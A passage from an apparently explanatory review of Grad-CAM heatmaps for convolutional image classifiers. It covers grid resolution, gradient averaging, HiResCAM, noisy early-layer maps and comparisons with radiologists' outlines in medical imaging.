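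The network's filters can also make it harder to place targets only a pixel or two wide. Filters with an odd width and a stride of 2 use some pixels more often than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard of pixels with strong and weak influence on the output. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* reports that this imbalance makes small changes to an image harder for a network to detect, although it slightly improves ordinary classification. A speck of calcium that falls on weak pixels may have little effect on any cell of the final map.

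### Diffuse targets

Grad-CAM can also fail on large targets when the evidence is spread thinly. A faint change across a third of a scan covers about 16 cells on a 7 by 7 grid, far above the threshold, but each cell receives only a small share of the evidence.

In a network with the CAM ending, the score depends on the sum of the cells' contributions. A compact lesion that adds 8 to one cell therefore raises the class score as much as a diffuse one that adds 0.5 to each of 16 cells. Suppose a patch of healthy tissue elsewhere in each scan contributes 2. The heatmap still peaks on the compact lesion, but in the scan with the diffuse lesion it peaks on the healthy patch, and the lesion appears at only a quarter of the maximum brightness. This counts as a miss in the pointing game, even though 80% of the heatmap's mass lies inside the diffuse lesion.

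The ReLU can make this worse. If the normal tissue in each affected cell contributes −0.6, the compact lesion still has a value of 7.4, but the diffuse target falls to −0.1 in every cell and disappears when the ReLU sets those values to zero. A finer grid doesn't help, because it divides the same evidence among even more cells.

When evidence is scattered, both the size of each piece and the spacing between pieces limit localisation. Twenty specks of a tenth of a cell each add up to two cells, but the peak has to land on a single speck, so the relevant size is 0.1 cells. Two specks in the same row can only appear as separate peaks if a weaker cell lies between them, so the peaks must be at least 64 pixels apart in a ResNet-18 map. Because receptive fields overlap, the specks probably need to be even farther apart in practice.

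### A test on tumours and photographs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the cell count on two sets of images with targets of very different sizes. BRISC 2025 contains brain MRI slices with three types of tumour, each outlined pixel by pixel. They evaluated heatmaps on 859 slices in which the tumour covered 3.3% of the image on average. They also used 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC with boxes around the objects, which covered 44.4% of the image on average.

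The classifiers were two versions of EfficientNet, a family of compact convolutional networks. EfficientNet-B1 classified the scans with 97.9% accuracy and had a final grid of 8 by 8. EfficientNet-B0 classified the photographs and had a final grid of 7 by 7. For every method, the researchers took gradients of the class probability, whereas standard Grad-CAM uses the class score before it is converted to a probability.

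Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the target in 89.0% of the photographs but only 19.9% of the scans. The average object in the photographs covered about 22 cells of the final map, and the average tumour about two. The two sets also differ in subject, network and type of outline, so the results for the three tumour types are more informative.

| Tumour type | Slices | Average share of the image | Cells on the 8 × 8 grid | Grad-CAM pointing game | Grad-CAM median lift |
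|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 300 | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.84 |
| Glioma | 254 | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 1.30 |
| Meningioma | 305 | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 3.01 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance at locating pituitary tumours, which a randomly placed peak would hit about 1.4% of the time. Grad-CAM's median lift was also below that of a uniform map.

The researchers attribute this failure to the grid and argue that the peak will rarely fall inside a target smaller than a cell, however one calculates the weights. But their results show that the weights matter too. On the same 8 by 8 grid, the pointing-game hit rate for pituitary tumours ranged from 0.7% to 12.3% depending on the method. If tumours lay at random relative to the grid, an average size of 0.90 cells would permit a hit rate of up to 90%, far higher than any of these methods achieved.

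The true limit may be lower, because pituitary tumours don't appear at random positions. The pituitary gland is on the midline of the head, and the middle of an 8 by 8 grid is a boundary between cells. In slices that show the head from the front or from above, a small tumour could often sit between two columns of cell centres. The study did not examine this.

### Where a finer grid stops helping

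The cell count also implies that a finer grid should help small targets most. To test this, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their method, which gives each cell of a channel a separate weight. One version used only the final layer, and the other added an earlier layer with a grid of 30 by 30 for the scans and 28 by 28 for the photographs.

On the scans, using the earlier layer raised the overall pointing game score from 25.8% to 43.3%. For pituitary tumours, which occupy 12.7 cells on the finer grid, the score rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. It rose from 14.6% to 23.6% for gliomas and from 53.4% to 75.1% for meningiomas. Pituitary tumours, the smallest of the three, had the largest relative gain, but meningiomas gained slightly more in percentage points.

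The photographs cover a wider range of sizes. The next table gives the average change from adding the finer layer, in percentage points.

| Photographs | Number | Pointing game | Mass inside the target | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,401 | +3.6 | −0.49 | −2.9 |
| Target under 10% of the image | 186 | +14.5 | +0.45 | +1.5 |
| Target under 5% of the image | 103 | +21.4 | +0.55 | +3.3 |

For objects that covered more than 35% of the picture, the gain in the pointing game was only 1.0 point. A curve fitted to the photographs alone predicted a gain of 17.4 points for targets of the tumours' average size, and the measured gain on the scans was 17.5. The researchers warn against reading too much into this match. Across individual photographs, the rank correlation between target size and gain was only −0.158, so size explains little of the variation between pictures.

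Mass inside the target and IoU improved for small objects but worsened for the full set. The switch from improvement to decline came between the group of photographs whose average target covered 6.7% of the picture (3.3 cells) and the group whose average target covered 9.3% (4.5 cells). The researchers think this confirms the four-cell threshold.

Four cells is a reasonable rule of thumb for when to distrust the final layer, but the experiment doesn't establish it as a sharp boundary. The threshold comes from an argument about where the peak falls. The pointing game measures this, and its result never changed sign. The 3.3 and 4.5 cells are averages over groups that include all the smaller targets, so they don't show at what size an individual target stops benefiting. On the scans, the change in mass inside the target switched sign well below four cells. Mass rose for tumours under 5% of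 the image, which averaged 1.2 cells, but fell slightly over the whole set, which averaged 2.1 cells.

### Why the count is only an upper bound

Gliomas occupied nearly as many cells as meningiomas (2.47 against 2.98), yet Grad-CAM hit meningiomas five times as often. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that the number of cells limits what a heatmap can resolve but doesn't predict what it will resolve. Grad-CAM can still miss a target that fills many cells if the network's evidence lies elsewhere, if other tissue produces a stronger response, or if the weights favour the wrong channels. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) showed that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use, so even a bright cell in the right place is weak evidence.

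For gliomas, the researchers suspect that some of the evidence lies outside the annotated outline. A meningioma grows from the membranes around the brain and usually has a sharp edge, so most of what distinguishes it is inside the outline. A glioma grows into the surrounding brain tissue, often causes swelling there, and can displace neighbouring structures. A classifier might recognise a glioma by the swelling or displacement, and a heatmap that marked those signs would be faithful to the classifier but score badly on localisation. This is plausible but untested, because the study did not alter the tissue around the gliomas to see whether the classifier's output changed.

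## Why are Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers noisy?

Earlier layers have grids fine enough for many small targets. The lung nodule that filled a quarter of a cell in ResNet-18's final layer fills almost four cells on the 28 by 28 grid. But Grad-CAM maps from these layers tend to show speckle and outlines all over the image, as the layer-by-layer examples from Selvaraju and colleagues suggested.

Later studies measured how much Grad-CAM's localisation worsens at earlier layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turned Grad-CAM maps of PASCAL VOC photographs into object outlines and compared them with the annotated ones. It used VGG-16, which has five convolutional stages, each with a coarser grid than the one before. The mean IoU was 25.3% at the last stage, 14.0% at the fourth and 10.1% at the first. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong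 and colleagues, 2020) used the pointing game to test Grad-CAM with ResNet-50, also on PASCAL VOC photographs. Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at the final layer, but at most of the other layers tested it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which scored 69.6%.

Several problems make Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers noisy. Some are in the activations and others are in the weights, and fixing one may not fix the others.

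### Channels that respond to every class

A channel in an early layer may respond to vertical edges, which cats, dogs and door frames all have. If the channel has a positive weight for "cat", the heatmap highlights the door frame too. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer to measure how much class information they contain. Its accuracy rose with depth in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so the activations that Grad-CAM adds up are less class-specific in earlier layers.

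This may matter less for low-level findings than for objects such as cats. If a first-layer filter detects white matter lesions by their brightness, as Siegel and colleagues describe, its channel marks the lesions directly. However, it also marks any equally bright tissue, and the heatmap also includes all the layer's other channels. Nearly all the early-layer tests in this section use photographs of objects, which may disadvantage early layers more than images of lesions would.

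### One weight cannot say where a response matters

Later layers can respond differently to similar edges in different places. An edge beside a cat's whiskers might raise the "cat" score, while a similar edge on a door frame has no effect. The gradients in those two cells then differ, but Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all cells, so every cell gets the same channel weights whatever the image shows there. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that if the channels respond to both dogs and cats, the heatmap has to highlight both.

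Averaging can even hide a target that the network used. For example, a layer might have two channels and 16 cells, one of which covers a lesion. Activation in channel 1 strongly raises the diagnosis score at the lesion and slightly lowers it elsewhere. Channel 2 responds only to healthy tissue and has a small positive gradient everywhere.

| | Lesion cell | Each of the other 15 cells |
|---|---|---|
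| Channel 1, gradient | 8 | −0.5 |
| Channel 1, activation | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times activation, cell by cell | 16 | −0.2 |

The fifteen small negative gradients nearly cancel the large positive one, so the weight of channel 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{8 + 15 \times (-0.5)}{16} = \frac{0.5}{16} \approx 0.031 .$$

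The weight of channel 2 is 0.1. Grad-CAM therefore gives the lesion 0.031 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.06 and every other cell 0.031 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 0.33. The heatmap is about five times brighter on healthy tissue than on the lesion. If we instead multiply the gradient by the activation in each cell before summing over channels, the lesion gets 16 and every other cell gets −0.2, so only the lesion remains after the ReLU.

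Suppose this layer feeds a single linear layer with no constant term, so the gradients are the linear layer's weights. The class score is then 16 − 15 × 0.2 = 13. If the lesion vanished and its cell took on the same activations as the others, the score would fall to 5.3, so more than half of the score depends on the cell that Grad-CAM shows as darkest.

A lesion's gradients enter the average only in proportion to its area. If a lesion covers 1% of a scan, the other 99% can easily determine the size and sign of a channel's weight.

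### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM is the cell-by-cell multiplication from the example:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

It comes with a guarantee for networks whose final convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. In such a network the class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the activations:

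$$y^c = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient $g^k_{ij}$ is the weight $w^k_{ij}$, so before the ReLU, each cell of the HiResCAM map equals the amount that the cell adds to the score or subtracts from it. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's weights with their average, so it can highlight a cell that added nothing to the class score or lowered it. In the 16-cell example, the HiResCAM values add up to the score of 13, while the Grad-CAM values add up to about 5.

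The guarantee covers only the final convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin cannot prove it for either method at earlier layers, or in networks that end in several fully connected layers. They knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every layer and architecture. Even at the final layer, the guarantee applies to cells, whose values can depend on pixels some distance away.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in which the final layer feeds a fully connected layer without pooling. On 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM matched object outlines slightly better, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers also compared the maps for 250 pairs of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, smoother and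 more focused on the object.

Draelos and Carin argue that Grad-CAM spreads its highlights beyond the places the network used, and that on photographs this spread covers more of the object. If so, Grad-CAM localises objects in photographs better because its maps are less faithful to what the network used. In two chest CT scans with lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are selected examples, but they fit the arithmetic above. Spreading a highlight does little harm when the target is a large cat, but it can be misleading when the target is a small abnormality next to other organs.

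### The average as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put the objection to averaging into a more general form. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row for each of the $N$ cells and one column per channel. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $N$ ones, Grad-CAM's channel weights are $\frac{1}{N}G^\top \mathbf{1}$. Writing the same weights into every cell gives the matrix

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top G ,$$

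which is the projection of each channel's gradients onto a uniform spatial pattern. The projection keeps the part of the gradients that is the same everywhere and discards all variation from place to place.

To show what this costs, they consider a small change $\Delta A$ in the activations. The class score changes by about $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$, the sum of every gradient times the change in its activation. A heatmap with weights $W$ implies a change of $\langle W, \Delta A\rangle$ instead. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between them:

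$$\big|\langle G, \Delta A\rangle - \langle W, \Delta A\rangle\big| \le \lVert G - W\rVert \,\lVert \Delta A\rVert ,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM's $W$ has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single spatial pattern. A standard theorem gives the rank-one matrix closest to $G$: it uses the pattern that accounts for most of the gradients, which one can find by singular value decomposition. Grad-CAM fixes the pattern in advance, so its bound can never be lower than that of the best pattern. The two are equal only if the uniform pattern is itself a best one.

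The proof compares upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves. Grad-CAM predicts the change in score as well as the full gradients do if a channel's activations all rise by the same amount, but it can do very badly if the change is confined to a lesion. In the 16-cell example, the uniform pattern keeps only 0.3% of the sum of squared gradients, while the best single pattern keeps 99.8%. Real gradients are spread over more patterns. In the images that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured, the best pattern kept 30% to 35% of the sum of squares, and the best five together kept 63% to 69%.

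Their brain tumour experiment shows the practical effect. On the same layer of the same EfficientNet, the median lift was 1.65 for Grad-CAM and 2.02 for HiResCAM. For pituitary tumours, HiResCAM raised the median lift from 0.84 to 1.61, but the pointing game score rose only from 1.3% to 5.7%. On the photographs, where the targets were much larger, the median lift was 1.53 for Grad-CAM and 1.63 for HiResCAM. All these maps came from the deepest convolutional layer, so they show how averaging affects localisation there, not in an early layer.

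### Where averaging loses nothing

In a network with the CAM ending, such as a ResNet, the final layer's gradients don't vary within a channel, so averaging leaves them unchanged. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in this case, apart from scaling, and so do Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing game results on ResNet-50 are consistent with this. Cell-by-cell multiplication scored 90.2% at its best layer, the final one, compared with 90.3% for Grad-CAM.

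When the final-layer map of an ordinary ResNet-18 shows a lesion in the wrong place, the cause must therefore be the coarse grid, the activations or what the classifier has learned. Averaging the gradients does not cause the error, and HiResCAM would produce the same map.

EfficientNet also ends in global average pooling, yet the two methods gave different results on the brain tumours. The likely reason is that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the activations from just before the network's last Swish function, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Its slope depends on the value in each cell, so the gradients vary across the grid even though the pooling treats all cells alike. A single non-linear step between the chosen layer and the pooling is enough to make the methods' results differ, and an early layer has dozens of these steps between it and the pooling.

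### Gradients that jump

Every ReLU acts as a switch for the gradient. It lets the gradient through if its input is positive and blocks it otherwise. Consider a score that rises with an activation *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays level, which a network can compute as

$$y = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) .$$

When *a* rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the gradient drops from 1 to 0, although the score changes by only 0.01. The gradient in an early layer depends on thousands of such switches, and a slight change to the image flips some of them.

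This effect takes its name from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), in which Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues compared gradients with white and brown noise. In white noise, neighbouring values are unrelated, while in brown noise each value is the previous one plus a small random step, so neighbours are similar. The gradients of a plain 50-layer network looked like white noise. Those of networks with skip connections (ResNets), which add a layer's input to its output, fell between the two. The correlation between gradients shrinks exponentially with depth in plain networks, but only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers in ResNets with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each channel.

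Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, not heatmaps. But earlier layers have more switches between them and the class score, so their gradients should be more erratic. In HiResCAM, this noise appears directly in the map as speckle. Grad-CAM's averaging removes some of it, but the rest affects the weight of a whole channel. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) plots the channel weights for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. In the last of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, Grad-CAM's most heavily weighted channels highlighted the fish. One group earlier, the weights were noisier and more uniform, and even the top channel did not highlight it.

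### More of the network to explain

Gradients describe how the score responds to small changes in the activations, but a heatmap is supposed to explain the whole score. At a layer that feeds average pooling and a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradients are accurate for changes of any size. At an earlier layer, they are accurate only until a later unit, such as a ReLU, switches on or off. Grad-CAM still multiplies them by the full activation, which assumes that the gradient would stay the same if the activation fell to zero.

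In the example where the score levels off, an activation of 3 gives a score of 1 and a gradient of 0. The activation gets no credit, even though removing it would reduce the score to 0. This error is called saturation. It is distinct from noise and would remain even if the gradients were perfectly smooth. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, lists saturation and noise in shallow layers as separate weaknesses of gradient-based methods.

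*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes the choice of layer as a cut through the network. Everything before the cut is treated as preprocessing, and the heatmap explains only what comes after it. When the cut is at the final layer, Grad-CAM is explaining little more than a linear classifier. An earlier cut makes the explanation harder to produce, but the map then covers more of the network's computation.

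### A test on grids of photographs

Rao and colleagues compared explanation methods at the same layers of seven networks (VGG11, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet). They selected ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and tiled four from different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. They then used each method to explain the score for one of the four classes and measured the share of the heatmap's total positive value that fell in that class's quarter, which would be 25% for a uniform map.

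In all seven networks, Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the final layer. When Rao and colleagues applied it to the input pixels of VGG19, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, whatever their class, and its median score was below 25%.

Two methods that do not average over cells, input times gradient and integrated gradients, improved more steadily with depth. Input times gradient multiplies every value by its own gradient, which at an inner layer is essentially HiResCAM. Integrated gradients does the same but averages the gradients over a series of inputs from a blank one to the real one. Researchers have often criticised both methods for noisy maps, but at the final layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Researchers usually apply them to pixels and apply Grad-CAM to the final layer, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from the layer rather than the method.

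A map that highlights another quarter of the grid can be correct, because the network processes all four photographs together. In one grid with two breeds of dog, for example, the second dog also affected the score for the first. To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues built a setting called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so the other three could not influence its score. They also put a second photograph of the top left class at the bottom right.

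Grad-CAM's final-layer maps highlighted both photographs, although only the top left one could have affected the score. This happened because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid. If a channel has a gradient of 0.4 in every cell of the top left quarter and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.1, and Grad-CAM uses that weight in every cell. A dog's ear that activates the channel at 5 then gets 0.5 in the heatmap in either photograph. Multiplying each activation by the gradient in its own cell would give 2 in the top left photograph and 0 in the other.

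Input times gradient and integrated gradients were almost perfect in this setting because the gradients in the disconnected photographs are exactly zero. Rao and colleagues call the test a coarse check that every faithful method should pass. The test does not measure whether a map highlights the right part of the connected photograph. A milder version, in which receptive fields could cross the borders between photographs, gave similar results.

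The same error could occur in a medical image if a network relied on only one region. Grad-CAM could then highlight similar tissue elsewhere that had no effect on the score.

### How much of the noise averages out?

The speckle in early maps contains some information about location, which blurring can reveal. Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients and input times gradient. On VGG19, both methods then located the correct quarter of the image grid much better, and wider filters helped more. With a filter 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though its maps covered the whole network. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning that they found more of the same grids easy.

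In a ReLU network, the products of input and gradient over the whole image add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. Their total over a region can therefore be informative even when the individual values look random, probably because the errors of neighbouring pixels partly cancel.

Batch normalisation can break this cancellation. Blurring did not systematically improve input times gradient on ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation, or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation added, though it did improve integrated gradients on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suggest that the recentring makes the signs of the values entering the next layer effectively random. The information about whether a feature counts for or against the class then ends up in the normalisation constants, which input times gradient ignores.

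Blurring removes the detail that makes an earlier layer useful for locating small targets. The 257-pixel filter has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, four times the width of a cell in VGG19's final layer. The blurred map can still show which photograph in a grid matters, since each is 224 pixels wide, but the filter would spread a 16-pixel lesion across much of the scan.

### Better weights for early channels

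Lee and colleagues' Relevance-CAM instead keeps the early activations and replaces the gradients. It still gives each channel one weight, but computes it using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network. Each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs according to how much they contributed. A channel's weight is the total relevance that reaches it, after subtracting the relevance for other classes.

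Lee and colleagues compared the maps with boxes around the objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives the IoU for each of the network's four groups of layers. Score-CAM, which they also tested, uses no gradients. It masks the image with each channel in turn and weights the channel by the resulting class score.

| Group of layers | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
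|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 4 (final) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods add up the same activations with one weight per channel, so their maps differ only because of the weights. An early map of a large object does not have to fail just because early channels are simple and each gets a single weight. In ResNet-50, bad weights account for much of the problem.

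Lee and colleagues attribute those weights to shattered gradients, but their comparison changes two things at once. A gradient measures only how sensitive the score is to an activation, while relevance also depends on the activation's strength, so saturated channels could explain part of the gain. Rao and colleagues found that relevance propagation localises well at early layers when its rules favour positive contributions, probably because such rules carry the final layer's pattern back towards the image. Relevance-CAM may also get some of its precision this way. Score-CAM doesn't propagate anything backwards, so its smaller gain is clearer evidence that the gradients cause the noise.

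The activations mattered more in VGG-16. Lee and colleagues kept only the half of the pixels with the highest values in a map and measured how far the class probability fell. A smaller drop indicates a better map.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group 2 | 74.9% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50, final layer | 23.1% | 21.5% |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | 85.4% | 72.3% |
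| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.2% | 22.4% |

Better weights halved the drop at the early layer of ResNet-50 but helped VGG-16 much less. Lee and colleagues infer that the early layers of VGG-16 extract little class-specific information. Even in ResNet-50, early maps were not fully class-specific. For a photograph of a magpie, the map from the first group marked both the bird and the rod it was sitting on.

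### Cutting off small gradients

Dong and colleagues kept the gradients but filtered them. Their method, LTGrad-CAM, sets all negative gradients to zero before averaging, and optionally the smallest positive ones as well, on the assumption that small gradients contain the most noise. In the 16-cell example, this removes the fifteen negative gradients of channel 1 and raises its weight from 0.031 to 0.5. The lesion now gets 1.0 and the other cells 0.8, so the peak moves to the lesion by a small margin. But the map also makes the healthy cells look like strong evidence for the diagnosis, when each of them slightly lowered the score.

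On the VOC photographs, removing negative gradients at the last stage of VGG-16 raised the mean IoU from 25.3% to 26.2%. This filter helped more when Dong and colleagues added together the maps from all five stages, as their full method does. It then raised the IoU from 21.6% to 26.9%, and also removing the smallest 20% of positive gradients raised it to 28.3%. Since the combined maps include the early stages, the larger gain suggests that the filter removes noise there.

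On KSDD2, a set of photographs of industrial surfaces with defects, ordinary final-layer Grad-CAM scored 25.7% and the full method scored 35.4%. The two methods differ in the layers they use as well as in the filter, so we can't tell from these scores how much the filter contributed. Removing too many gradients lowered the scores again, presumably because the filter began to remove the target too.

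SIS-CAM, a newer method, squares the gradients and refines the map over several rounds. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes it as a response to noisy gradients. Squaring makes the large gradients dominate, but it also removes their sign, which distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Two other methods, SVD-Grad-CAM (2024) and PCG-CAM (2025), extract the dominant pattern from the gradients but still reduce each channel to one weight. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran both on the final layer of their brain tumour classifier. The median lifts were 1.63 and 1.64, no better than Grad-CAM's 1.65, although PCG-CAM raised the pointing game score from 19.9% to 24.6%. Their own method also extracts the dominant patterns but keeps a separate weight for every cell, and reached a lift of 2.19 on the same layer.

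## When a heatmap misses a finding, is the map or the model at fault?

Suppose a classifier correctly reports a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), but the Grad-CAM map is brightest somewhere else. Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence because of its coarse grid or its weights. Or the network may have recognised the tube that doctors insert to drain the air, in which case the map correctly shows what the network used. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax can't distinguish these two cases, because the map misses the outline in both. The brain tumour experiment left the same question open for gliomas.

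A feature like the tube, which accompanies the diagnosis but isn't a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists chest tubes and the markers on portable X-rays as examples. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. High test accuracy does not rule out a shortcut, because the test images often contain the same accidental link as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

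A map that misses the lesion can therefore be useful. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two melanoma classifiers of equal quality. The maps for one highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. This evidence came from both Grad-CAM and SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The study proposes treating a map that is clearly off the lesion as a warning to ignore the prediction. It adds that a map on the lesion is not enough to show that the classifier has learned anything clinically meaningful.

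### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Two studies from the early 2020s compared heatmaps with expert outlines on a large scale. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven explanation methods on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which gave a human score to compare with the maps' scores.

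Grad-CAM generally localised better than the other six methods and did best with DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network. The researchers used an ensemble of 30 such networks and counted only X-rays on which the ensemble had correctly reported the finding, so that classification errors would not count against the maps.

Grad-CAM still did worse than the radiologists. Its pointing game score was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings, and its IoU for five. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, the average gap was 29.4% for the pointing game and 26.6% for IoU. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than theirs. Consolidation often has blurred edges, so the radiologists may have disagreed about its outline.

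The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. The abstract of the journal version mentions only size and shape. We would expect this pattern from the geometry of the grid, but it doesn't prove that the grid was responsible. Small findings are also harder for a network to learn, which makes it more likely to rely on a shortcut.

The two explanations are hard to separate for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The ensemble detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But Grad-CAM's peak fell on a device in only 35.7% of cases, and its IoU was 0.163. A thin tube fills only a small part of each cell it crosses, so Grad-CAM could easily misplace it. But the network might also have recognised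 patients with devices from other signs of intensive care. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the method caused the poor localisation.

They also found that Grad-CAM localised better when the model was more confident. That would make sense if some of the misses came from a network that had not found the disease. But a large, obvious finding makes a network more confident and is also easier to place on a coarse grid, so the correlation does not prove that the model was at fault.

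Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with pneumothorax outlined and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel of a map as a separate prediction. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the target, and recall is the share of the target that is highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both across all brightness thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1.

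The simplest comparison was an "average mask", made by averaging the outlines or boxes of all the patients in the training and validation sets. It is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the X-ray being assessed.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (a smoothed form of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
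| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mask on pneumothorax and scored below it on pneumonia. The networks in the last row learned from outlines and boxes, and their scores show that the X-rays contain enough information to locate the disease much better than Grad-CAM did. The classifiers learned only from yes-or-no labels, so they may not have used this information.

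Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A method passed if its maps from before and after this change differed at least as much as its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. Grad-CAM passed on both sets of images, while XRAI, which had localised best, failed on both. XRAI assigns importance to whole regions of similar pixels, so the shape of its maps probably comes partly from the image. A good match with an expert's outline is therefore weak evidence that a map depends on what the network has learned.

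In another test, the researchers trained the same architecture twice from different starting weights. On pneumothorax, the similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.976. The maps alone don't show whether the two classifiers relied on different evidence or Grad-CAM was unstable.

### Later reviews by clinicians

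Later studies disagree widely about how well Grad-CAM matches expert judgement. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correct predictions and found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly, while 9% showed visible attention to artefacts. The 95% figure is lenient because it includes partial matches, and the review left out wrong predictions, where the model may rely on shortcuts more often.

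*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing game score of 91% on 912 CT images. The few lesions that Grad-CAM missed or barely highlighted were mostly nodules that were under 3 mm or had low contrast. The three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scans a second time.

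*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reported much worse results on whole 3D scans. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

All three studies measure localisation rather than faithfulness, and even that is uncommon. In their October 2026 review of 3D medical imaging, Bhati and colleagues found that only 4 of 32 studies measured the quality of their maps. The others mostly relied on visual inspection or comparison with the expected anatomy.

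### Planting a signal that the network must use

To test the method separately from the model, researchers can add an artificial signal to the images and make sure the model relies on it. If the map then misses the signal, the method is at fault.

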